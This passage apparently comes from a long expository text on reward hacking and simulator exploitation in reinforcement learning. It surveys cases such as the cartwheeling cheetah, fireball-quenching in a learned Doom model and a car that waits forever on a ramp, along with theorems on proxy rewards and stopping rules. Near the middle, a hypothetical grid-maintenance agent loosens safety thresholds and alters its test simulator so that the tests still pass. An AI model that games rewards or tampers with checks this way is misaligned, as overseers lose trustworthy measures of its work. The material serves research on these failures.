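Here Δx is the distance moved forward, and Δt is 0.05 seconds, or five engine steps. The penalty for effort is a tenth of the sum of the squares of six torque commands, each between −1 and 1, so it cannot exceed 0.6. An episode lasts 1,000 actions, even if the robot falls over. The return is therefore roughly 1,000 times the average speed in metres per second.

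In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) wanted to know whether a program could tune a learning algorithm better than experts could. They were not looking for exploits. The algorithm, PETS, trains several neural networks to predict how the robot will move and uses their predictions to plan its actions. It then carries out the plan in MuJoCo and learns from what happens. Its settings include the learning rate and how far ahead it plans. One of the tuning methods trained many copies of PETS with different settings, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best and altering many of the copied settings.

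Some of the tuned agents stopped running and cartwheeled instead. They built up far more speed this way, and the best returns were about ten times those from the experts' settings. In one set of runs, the top five agents had an average return of around 50,000, which is about 50 metres per second, or 180 km/h, by the formula above. Some agents went so fast that MuJoCo stopped with an overflow error, and the researchers ended the curves on their graphs once a third of the agents had failed this way.

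Zhang and colleagues blame a bug that let the forward speed grow towards infinity, but they do not trace it to a particular stage of the engine, so it is unclear at what point the cartwheel went from athletic to impossible. The neural networks do not seem to have been at fault, because the agents earned these scores in MuJoCo itself. PETS had learned to predict the faulty simulator well enough to exploit the bug.

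A variant of the tuning method hardly ever found the trick. A robot has to fall before it can learn to roll, but this variant went back to earlier, better-scoring agents whenever the current ones did badly, and so discarded those that stumbled or fell. Its agents reliably learned to run fast instead. Whether a training run exposes a fault can thus depend on details of the search that have nothing to do with the reward or the simulator.

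A capped reward would have removed the incentive to go so fast. In the Control Suite, which Tassa and colleagues had published three years earlier, the cheetah's reward rises in proportion to its speed up to 10 metres per second and then stays the same. A cheetah with that reward might still cartwheel, and the engine would still have the bug, but increasing its speed towards infinity would earn no extra reward.

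Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers on the cheetah study, later discussed the risks in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*. Lambert thinks the difference between simulation and reality protects robots from some of the most exploitative behaviour, because real bodies move more slowly and are bound by stricter physical laws. This is plausible for the cheetah, since no real robot of that kind will cartwheel at 180 km/h, but it is less reassuring for the aircraft. Lambert expects more trouble from agents that manage email or bank accounts, for example, because they can learn in the same digital environment they work in.

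### Strange but legal

Not every odd movement in a simulator is a physics exploit. In a standard test, a simulated humanoid is meant to walk forward as fast as it can, and the trial restarts if its torso drops below a certain height. Batra and colleagues removed the height limit. Their algorithm collects many different gaits and sorts them by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. They assumed that no gait could have values near zero, because a walker has to put its feet down. They told Dharna and colleagues that the humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

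A real robot could try this movement, since it doesn't require energy from nowhere or a body passing through the floor. How well the robot slid would depend on friction, which the simulator may have got wrong. The height limit had prevented the movement, but the researchers removed that limit on purpose and had asked for variety, so it is debatable whether the result was a failure.

Sims had a clearer failure of the same kind with walking creatures, whose fitness was their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some turned somersaults to keep moving. A real tower also gains speed as it falls, so Sims left the physics alone and gave each creature time to settle before the measurement began.

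### Simulators that learn

People programmed the physics engines in these cases, whereas a world model is a neural network that learns the transition model from recordings. Its errors are likely to be worst in situations the recordings do not cover. Model exploitation occurs when a policy does well under an imperfect transition model but badly under the true one.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early and unusually clear example in *World Models*. They used a task from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The agent earned one point for each time step it survived, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. The task counted as solved if the agent survived more than 750 steps on average over 100 attempts.

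The researchers recorded an agent acting at random. One neural network learned to compress each frame of the game into a short list of numbers. Another learned to predict the next list from the current one, the action and its own memory of earlier steps. Its predictions were probabilities, so the researchers could imitate the game by repeatedly sampling a next list and feeding it back in. A very small controller then learned to play the imitation without playing the real game.

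In the first experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing a single fireball in some attempts. It could also put out fireballs as they began to form by moving in certain ways, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the predicting network's memory as an input, much as if a player could see inside the game engine. It could therefore learn which movements changed that memory to its advantage. Such exploits usually lead to states unlike those in the recordings, which the network predicts poorly.

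The researchers could also change the temperature, a setting that controls how random the predictions are. At a temperature of 0.1, the imitation game had almost no randomness and the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. The conference version of *World Models*, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports that controllers trained at this setting got the perfect score of 2,100 in the imitation most of the time but did worse in the real game than a policy that acted at random. This failure differs from putting out fireballs because no policy could lose, so the score gave the controller no reason to learn to dodge.

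Raising the temperature makes the imitation of the game less predictable, so a trick that relies on a precise response is less likely to work. Ha and Schmidhuber found that this limited the exploitation, and their final agent solved the real task.

### Imagined grasps

World models have since progressed from simulating a single room in Doom to generating realistic video. *Dreamer 4*, for example, trained a Minecraft agent inside a video model that had learned largely from recordings. Robot policies are often vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes the aim as replacing expensive practice on physical robots with practice in a learned simulator.

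*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the world model's video shows a robot successfully grasping an object, but the grasp fails when a real robot attempts it. During training, another neural network classifies the predicted frames as success or failure, so a grasp that works only in the video earns the same reward as one that would work on a real robot. Training can therefore teach the policy to exploit the model's errors.

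They give two reasons why the errors grow. The model predicts each stretch of video partly from frames it generated, so a small early mistake affects everything after it. The policy also changes as it learns, and starts doing things that aren't in the recordings. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), another survey, likewise notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which works by changing the policy.

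Sims could fix the collision code permanently, but a world model has no faulty line of code to correct. Jiang and colleagues instead start many of the imagined attempts shortly before a critical moment, such as a grasp, so that the model has fewer frames to predict. After a first round of training, they also record the improved policy in use and retrain the world model on the recordings.

They tested this on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, starting from a policy trained to imitate one demonstration per task. Each further training method could use 2,500 recorded attempts from each of the benchmark's four task groups. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

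| Further training | All tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 13.8 |
| Reinforcement learning in the benchmark itself | 44.6 | 14.6 |
| WMPO, an earlier method using a world model | 50.9 | 13.8 |
| WoVR | 69.5 | 35.8 |

Training in a world model can be useful, since both methods that used one beat direct practice overall. Jiang and colleagues take WMPO's lack of progress on long tasks as a sign that its world model was too unreliable for those tasks. But WoVR also used a video model with almost four times as many parameters, so the comparison does not show how much of WoVR's advantage came from preventing exploitation. A single imaginary grasp also does not show that the policy had learned to provoke the error, because the model could have been wrong about a sensible attempt. The Doom case is better evidence of exploitation, since the researchers saw the controller put out fireballs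 as they formed.

Other groups also retrain the simulator as the policy changes. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) starts with a small set of recordings for each task, typically fewer than 50 successes and 50 near misses. Its world model predicts the reward as well as the video, and the updated policy's attempts are added to the set for the next round. The near misses matter because a model trained only on successes has little basis for predicting a failure.

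*Sword* (2026), which came out three months after WoVR, reports that existing learned simulators still make severe errors when the lighting changes or objects are in new positions. It varied the visual style of the training videos and added depth and object outlines, so that the model would learn how things move and not just how they look. As a result, its policies succeeded more often on LIBERO, though most of its comparisons were with WoVR alone.

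*HaWMPO* (2026) assumes that some predictions will be wrong and tries to reduce their effect on learning. An additional model estimates how unreliable each imagined attempt is, and the learning algorithm gives less weight to those rated less reliable. This also improved results on LIBERO. But the researchers chose by hand the signs of error that the additional model learned from, such as inconsistent depth, and they acknowledge that these may not cover every kind of error. A policy trained this way could still earn full reward from errors that the model misses.

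## What theory proves about proxy rewards and imperfect simulators

Researchers found most of these faults one at a time, after an agent had exploited them. A designer would prefer to know beforehand whether a proxy reward or a simulator is safe to optimise. Theorists have proved that almost any imperfect proxy or simulator ranks some policies in the wrong order. They have proved less about how much harm this does, or whether training will find those policies.

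### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition that later work builds on. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

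A designer who replaced π′ with π would see the score improve while the real result got worse. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when one is actually better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

In one example, a household robot decides which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom or the kitchen. Each clean room is truly worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a plan with a higher proxy score is never truly worse. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and nothing for cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth more. A proxy that weights all the rooms equally can also be hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points, a proxy of 1 point per room scores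 cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth 3 points and the other two rooms are worth 2.5 together. If the kitchen were worth 2 points, the same proxy would be unhackable.

This robot has only eight policies. A neural network usually gives each action a probability that can vary continuously, which makes an unhackable proxy much harder to find. For example, under the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom, a robot that always cleans only the attic and the kitchen has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2. If another robot always cleans the attic, never cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom one time in ten, its proxy return and its true return are both 1.1. The second robot is worse but has the higher proxy return. This happens because the proxy gives cleaning the attic alone the same score as cleaning the attic and the kitchen,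 so even a small chance of also cleaning the bedroom puts the second robot ahead.

Skalse and colleagues proved that something similar happens in every finite environment. They call a reward trivial if every policy gets the same return, and two rewards equivalent if they put all policies in the same order. Their main theorem is that if a set of policies Π contains an open set, then any two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable on Π are equivalent on Π:

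J₁(π) < J₁(π′) if and only if J₂(π) < J₂(π′), for all π and π′ in Π

An open set contains, around each of its policies, every other policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. The set of all policies contains an open set. The same is true of the set of policies whose proxy return is within any small margin of the best, and of the set of nearly deterministic policies. The theorem therefore still applies if a designer considers only well-trained agents.

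The proof uses visit counts F(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The return is the sum of R(s, a)F(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in the visit counts. If two linear functions do not increase in the same direction, moving in some direction raises one and lowers the other, and an open set always allows a small move in that direction. The only safe changes to a reward are ones that preserve the whole order of policies, such as multiplying it by a positive number or adding potential-based shaping.

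Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, does allow a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. This holds for any true reward, as long as at least two policies in the set have different visit counts. They construct the proxy by gradually changing the true reward until two policies it ranked differently first tie, just before their order would reverse.

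*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in this proof. If the set contains only two policies, a proxy can rank them as the true reward does, reverse that ranking or make them tie. Agreement makes the proxy equivalent, reversal makes it hackable, and a tie makes it trivial, so no proxy can be unhackable without being equivalent or trivial. The same problem arises whenever the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. The corrected theorem excludes that case, which is rare and easy to avoid.

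Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A reversal that lowers the true return by a billionth of a point counts as much as one that lowers it drastically. The definition also counts policies with low proxy return and high true return, which training is unlikely to find, such as an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since the theorem proves only that a reversed pair exists somewhere in the set.

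### Exploitable simulators

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to transition models. The reward is now correct and stays fixed, while T is the true transition model and T′ is the simulator's. The two are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

So π is better than π′ in reality but worse in the simulator. For example, the controller that extinguished fireballs in the imitation of Doom did well there but badly in the real game.

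The earlier proof does not carry over to simulators, because return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. If a robot is slightly more likely to slip on one step, the probabilities of all its later positions change. Rewards can also take any value, and changing the sign of a reward function gives another reward function, whereas transition probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

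The new proof instead considers how return changes with the policy. In a finite environment, return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so it has a gradient, the direction of change that increases it fastest. If the gradients under the two transition models point in different directions for some policy, then some small change to that policy raises its return in the simulator and lowers it in reality, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If the directions instead match throughout an open set, they must also match everywhere else because of the properties of these ratios, and the simulator then ranks all policies correctly. Therefore, two non-trivial transition models are exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set, unless the models are equivalent. The argument applies to any two ways of computing return, so it also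 proves the theorem on hackable rewards.

Mathematically, exploitation is a special case of hacking. If a simulator reverses the ranking of two policies, one can always construct a proxy reward that reverses their ranking in the real environment. The proxy scores each action in each state by how much more often one policy takes it than the other. Nobody would write such a reward for a robot, so the construction links the two theories but is not evidence that a better reward would have prevented a physics exploit.

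The converse is false. Suppose two buttons are always within reach. The true reward gives 1 point for pressing the red one, and the proxy gives 1 point for pressing the blue one. The two rewards are hackable because they rank a policy that always presses red and a policy that always presses blue in opposite orders. But each policy presses the same button in every state, so its true return is the same under every transition model, and no simulator error can reverse how the two policies rank by true return. An error could still reverse the ranking of policies that press red in some states and blue in others.

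For finite sets of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy reward also do not guarantee a simulator that is unexploitable without being equivalent to the real environment. The paper gives a task with three policies that every possible transition model ranks in the same order, so every simulator is equivalent. This poses no danger to a designer, because no simulator could be misleading about how those three policies rank. The paper leaves open what conditions would provide the guarantee for simulators.

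### A safe horizon

A more useful result comes from ignoring small reversals. Two transition models are ε-exploitable if some pair of policies differs by more than ε points of return under each model, in opposite directions. Assume that every reward is between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any event at the next step. The models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies as long as 1/(1 − γ) is no more than

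H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account. It is also the highest return the agent could get. H is the safe horizon.

Suppose a designer will accept reversals of up to 1 point (ε = 1) and the simulator's probabilities are wrong by at most 1 percentage point (δ = 0.01). Then the safe horizon is H = ½ × (2 + √400) = 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.909. Making the simulator a hundred times as accurate (δ = 0.0001) lengthens the safe horizon about nine times, to 101, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.990.

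An example from the proof shows that no better formula could cover every case. An agent earns 1 point per step until it falls into a hole, after which it earns nothing. In reality, one action is safe and the other carries a 1 per cent risk of falling on each step, but the simulator has the two the wrong way round. At an effective horizon of 11, always choosing the safe action is worth 11 points and always choosing the risky one is worth 10, so an agent that follows the simulator loses 1 point. At an effective horizon of 100 (a discount factor of 0.99), the safe action is worth 100 points and the risky one about 50. The simulator's error per step is the same in both cases, but the loss is larger in the second because later rewards count for more.

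Most simulators do better than this worst case. In one of the paper's examples, with a δ of 0.81 and a discount factor of 0.9, the largest reversal within a simple family of policies was 0.66 points, while the theorem's upper limit was 8.79.

The theorem is also of little help with an ordinary physics engine. If a deterministic engine puts a robot's foot a millimetre from where it would really land, the predicted next state is completely wrong by the theorem's measure. δ is then 1 and the safe horizon is only 1 + ε steps, even if the millimetre makes no difference to the robot. A designer of a walking robot would need a measure of error that accounts for distance.

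### Why harder search makes errors worse

Suppose that every policy has a true value of 0, and that the simulator's estimate of each one has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The simulator is not biased towards any particular policy. But a search keeps the policy with the highest estimate, and that estimate is probably the highest because of a large positive error.

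If every policy is worth nothing, but the policies' estimated values are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, the best-looking of 10 policies will appear to be worth about 15 on average. The best-looking of 1,000 will appear to be worth about 32, and the best-looking of a million about 49. These figures come from an approximation in which the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 is (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*).

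James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that applies to any unbiased estimates. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. The chosen option's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's difference averages zero, so the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

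Two differences between real searches and this example reduce the bias. Similar policies tend to share the same errors, so a million slight variations on one gait are not a million independent draws. Policies also differ in true value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised some of the original paper's figures but confirmed that the bias shrinks as the options become more different. If one option is far better than the rest, it usually ranks first because of its true value rather than an error in its estimate.

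A search can also find a better policy while overestimating its value. Suppose the policies' true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 10, the same as the errors, instead of all being 0. On average, half of the chosen policy's estimated value is then real.

| Policies tried | Winner's apparent value, all truly worth 0 | Winner's apparent value, true values vary | Winner's true value, true values vary |
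|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 22 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 46 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 49 | 69 | 34 |

In this case a harder search finds better policies, though the disappointment also grows. When errors are rare but very large, a harder search can find worse policies. Suppose one policy in a thousand triggers a bug that adds 1,000 points in the simulator and makes the policy useless in reality. A search of 10 policies has a 1 per cent chance of including such a policy, and a search of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. A search of a million is almost certain to include many, and one of them will get the highest score. Because training follows rising scores instead of sampling at random, it may reach the bug much sooner.

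In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed mathematically how large errors in a learned reward affect language models trained on it. Such training usually penalises the model for behaving differently from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. If the reward errors are light-tailed, meaning that large ones are extremely rare, relaxing the penalty lets true value rise without limit. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues measured several reward models and found errors consistent with light tails. This is reassuring for those models, but the bug that let HalfCheetah's speed grow towards infinity suggests that errors in simulators can be much larger.

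Simulators have an optimistic bias even when the programmer's errors in settings such as a robot's mass and friction balance out. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that a policy optimised under such errors will, on average, perform better in simulation than on the target system. Training on many simulators with different settings can help, and *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that under some conditions the resulting policy loses little performance in the real environment.

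### How far to optimise a proxy

If optimising a proxy reward helps at first and does harm later, a designer could stop before the harm begins. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true return can rise and then fall as the proxy is optimised, and derives a rule for when to stop.

In a variation on the cleaning robot example, the robot has 30 minutes. Putting a unit of dirt in the bin takes 2 minutes, and covering one with a rug takes 1. The proxy reward is 1 point for each unit that is no longer visible. The true reward is 3 points for each unit in the bin and −1 for each unit under a rug. If the robot starts by doing nothing, an algorithm that follows the steepest increase in proxy return will increase the amounts binned and covered equally. After 10 units of each, the robot has used all 30 minutes, and its proxy and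 true returns are both 20.

From then on, the proxy return can rise only if the robot bins less dirt to make time to cover more. Each unit it doesn't bin frees enough time to cover two more. Training ends with 30 units under rugs, a proxy return of 30 and a true return of −30. The proxy stayed the same throughout, and the change came from the robot running out of time.

Karwowski and colleagues use visit counts instead of the two amounts of dirt, and the possible combinations of counts form a many-sided solid. Each reward corresponds to a direction. As long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving through the interior in the proxy's direction increases both returns. Each time the path meets a face of the solid, it has to turn, and true return may fall along the new direction.

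The stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. It stops training when the gain in proxy return per unit of distance travelled falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. In the cleaning example, the angle is about 63 degrees, so the threshold is 0.894 × 1.414, or about 1.26. The gain is 1.41 while the robot has time to spare and 0.45 afterwards, so the rule stops training at 10 units of each, where true return is highest on this path.

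Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy makes true return fall. They generated small environments, such as grids and trees, with random rewards, and made each proxy by blending the true reward with another random reward. As they optimised the proxy with increasing pressure, true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Engineers do not choose rewards at random or make proxies by blending in the true reward, so this figure is weak evidence of how often the fall happens in practice. The experiments do show that optimising an imperfect proxy often does not cause it.

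The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment, because it has to protect against every true reward within the angle θ. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. A designer can estimate θ by having experts judge some of the agent's behaviour, but that requires a way to measure the true objective.

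*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from the observation that designers choose a proxy because it matches the true objective in the behaviour they are used to seeing. It therefore defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions of a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, ranking two good policies in the wrong order is not hacking if it does no harm, and neither is optimising a reward that was never related to the objective.

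They then prove a lower limit on true performance. If gains over the base policy are measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visit counts have moved from the base policy's. If the new policy spends half its time in a situation where the base policy spent 1 per cent, χ² is about 24. With a correlation of 0.8, the subtracted term is 0.6 × √24, or about 3, so the theorem guarantees a true gain only if the proxy gain is more than about 3 standard deviations. If the new policy enters a state that the base policy never visits, as often happens in a physics exploit, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

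The bound suggests penalising unfamiliar states. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising unfamiliar actions cannot in general give the same protection, because a policy that acts almost normally at each step can still drift far from normal conditions over a long task. The theorem does not guarantee that a penalised policy will improve on the base policy, and the size of the penalty depends on r, which a designer can estimate only with some knowledge of the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the approach by training against a set of proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward, instead of a single proxy.

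Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that specifying an objective so fully that no limit on optimisation is needed would take an impractical amount of information. They imagine an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. They think the danger comes from the agent's competence, because an incompetent agent could hardly make either change.

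In this model, reward depends only on the outcome, and an outcome counts as catastrophic if it is much worse than what an untrained agent would achieve. A safe proxy needs at least D/p bits of information, where D measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. The bound divides by p because the first safe outcome on the designer's list may be unattainable, so the proxy needs fallbacks.

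The result depends heavily on its inputs. If 1 per cent of outcomes are safe and the agent should reach one 90 per cent of the time, D is about 5.5 bits. Even if only one outcome in a million is attainable, the total is 5.5 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure because they treat an outcome as the entire future history of a software system, and suppose that specifying one safe history might take terabytes. They also assume that rewards are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about a very similar one. A second version of the theorem groups similar outcomes together but still treats the groups as independent, although human preferences are presumably more regular than that.

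They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If some untrained policies are better than others, then however little information the designer provides, there is a proxy that does better than an untrained agent when optimised to a limited degree. The theorem gives no method for finding that degree.

### From a bad ranking to a bad policy

The existence theorems don't describe how training moves from one policy to another. Skalse and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about this, because deep reinforcement learning is unpredictable and often settles on policies that are far from optimal. A proxy that ranks two policies in the wrong order does harm only if training moves from the better policy to the worse one, or never reaches the better one.

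An inaccurate reward does not always lead to reward hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. This proxy still ranks answers correctly, so using it to choose the best of many answers does not make the true result worse. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward, depending on the conditions, may improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. A designer therefore can't tell from early improvement alone whether the true reward will keep improving.

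Errors in a proxy reward can do harm even without reward hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded outputs more likely in small steps. Suppose a bad output has a proxy reward above the policy's current average but below that of the best output. The best policy under the proxy is still the right one, but training can drift towards the bad output and stall there. The policy then performs poorly and has a mediocre proxy score, so a designer who looks only for suspiciously high scores would miss the problem.

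When a good policy and a bad one have the same proxy reward, the learning algorithm determines which one training produces. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines this for language models whose answers an automatic checker passes or fails. It derives conditions under which training favours wrongly accepted answers over correct ones, even though both earn the same reward. Osei's robot was in a similar situation, since it could either cover dirt or carry it to the bin.

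Skalse and colleagues conclude that a learned reward is almost certainly hackable. They recommend using it only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and then validating that policy before deploying it.

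## Controlled experiments on simulated traffic, epidemics and insulin dosing

The theorems don't establish whether training will find the policies that a proxy ranks wrongly. Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments on this question. They wrote a proxy reward and a true reward for each of nine tasks, trained agents on the proxy alone, and scored the resulting policies on both. They also made the agents more capable in several ways, to see whether the gap between the two scores grew.

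### Four environments and nine flawed rewards

In the traffic environment, the policy controls the acceleration of a few automated cars. The other cars have simulated human drivers, who go as fast as they can but brake when they get too close to the car in front. The policy's only inputs are the position and speed of its own cars and of the cars directly ahead of and behind them. In one road layout a ramp joins a highway, and in another the road narrows from four lanes to two and then to one.

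The epidemic environment simulates COVID-19 in a population based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day, the policy sees test results but not the true number of infections. It then raises, lowers or keeps the current restrictions, which have five levels. In the glucose environment, a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes eats meals and wears a sensor. Every five minutes, the policy chooses an insulin dose based on the last four hours of doses and noisy glucose readings. The fourth environment is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

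The table lists the flaw in each proxy and what happened to the true reward as the policy's neural network got larger.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Did true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
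| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Weights | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Concept | Yes, but not suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Surviving without shooting replaces game score | Concept | No |

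As the first section explained, a proxy can give the right aims the wrong weights, measure the wrong quantity for an aim (a wrong concept), or cover too small a domain (too narrow a scope). True reward fell for one of the four proxies with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the only one with too narrow a scope. Nine proxies are too few to show that wrong concepts are more dangerous than wrong weights, especially since the researchers chose how wrong to make the weights.

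### More capable agents, lower true reward

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the neural networks, changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In the settings where true reward fell, larger networks typically earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Because a larger network does not always make a more capable agent, they also varied three other things, each in one environment.

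The first was training time, in the version of Riverraid that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Both rewards rose at first, but with further training the true reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The table covers only network size, so it counts this proxy as harmless. If it also covered training time, it would show true reward falling for six of the nine proxies instead of five.

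In the traffic environment, the researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. A smaller step let the policy control its cars more precisely, but true reward fell while proxy reward stayed about the same. In the epidemic environment, they gave the policy better information by testing more of the population at random. Proxy reward again showed no clear change, and true reward fell slightly.

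These last two results are weaker evidence that more capable agents exploit a proxy better, because the agents did not get more proxy reward. Perhaps many policies had nearly the same proxy reward, and the extra precision or information changed which one training produced.

Reward hacking can occur even when the proxy reward correlates highly with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation by running two policies 30 times each in each setting: one from the first 1 per cent of training and the one that later earned the most proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the later policy, but in most settings it was still high, even where reward hacking occurred. It was negative only when average speed replaced commuting time.

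Even that proxy would have looked sound to a designer who watched ordinary traffic. Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher average speeds went with shorter commutes under a policy that imitated human driving. Because the correlation depends on which behaviour the designer samples, it may not hold once training changes that behaviour.

### The car that would not merge

In the traffic simulation, an automated car waits on a ramp to join a busy highway. The true reward is for short commutes, while the proxy reward is for high average speed across all cars. Policies with small networks merged, which slowed highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because highway traffic no longer had to make room, but the people in the stopped car never arrived.

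An invented example shows how a car can raise the proxy reward, average speed, by stopping on the ramp. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second, so the average is 20. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 22 metres per second, and the average is 19 × 22 / 20 = 20.9.

Merging is better when measured by average commuting time instead of average speed. If the ramp car merges, each car takes 50 seconds to travel a kilometre. If it stops, the other 19 take about 45 seconds, but the average for all 20 reaches 58 seconds once the stopped car has waited five minutes, and 223 seconds after an hour. The average keeps rising because the stopped car's commuting time grows for as long as it waits, while its effect on average speed is limited to its own small share.

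The behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, a capability threshold at which the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour and true reward drops sharply. They found phase transitions in four of the nine settings, three in traffic and one in the epidemic. A designer who tested only smaller networks and assumed the trend would continue would have had no warning.

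The traffic example suggests one reason for the jump. A car that merges very slowly holds up everyone behind it, so it probably earns less proxy reward than a car that merges briskly or one that stops. If so, merging more and more slowly would lower the score before stopping raised it, and an agent would tend to either merge briskly or stop. An insulin dose, by contrast, can increase a little at a time, and true reward in the glucose environment did not fall suddenly.

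A very small network could merge acceptably. For a separate test of automatic detectors, the researchers needed an example of a trustworthy policy for each task, and for merging they used a network with a single layer of four units. One of the researchers also labelled policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards, leaving out ambiguous cases. Of the labelled policies, 7 of 23 were problematic for the average-speed task and 6 of 13 for the epidemic without political cost. These samples are small for locating a threshold. The labels are also hard to reconcile with the table above. Most labelled policies were problematic for both traffic proxies with wrong weights (7 of 10 and 9 of 12), but true reward fell with network size for only one of those proxies.

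### Early lockdowns, expensive insulin and a stationary plane

In the other environments, the agent's behaviour is less obviously wrong. When the epidemic proxy left out political cost, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, so anyone who cared only about health and the economy would prefer it. Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because restrictions without visible signs of illness may cause public unrest.

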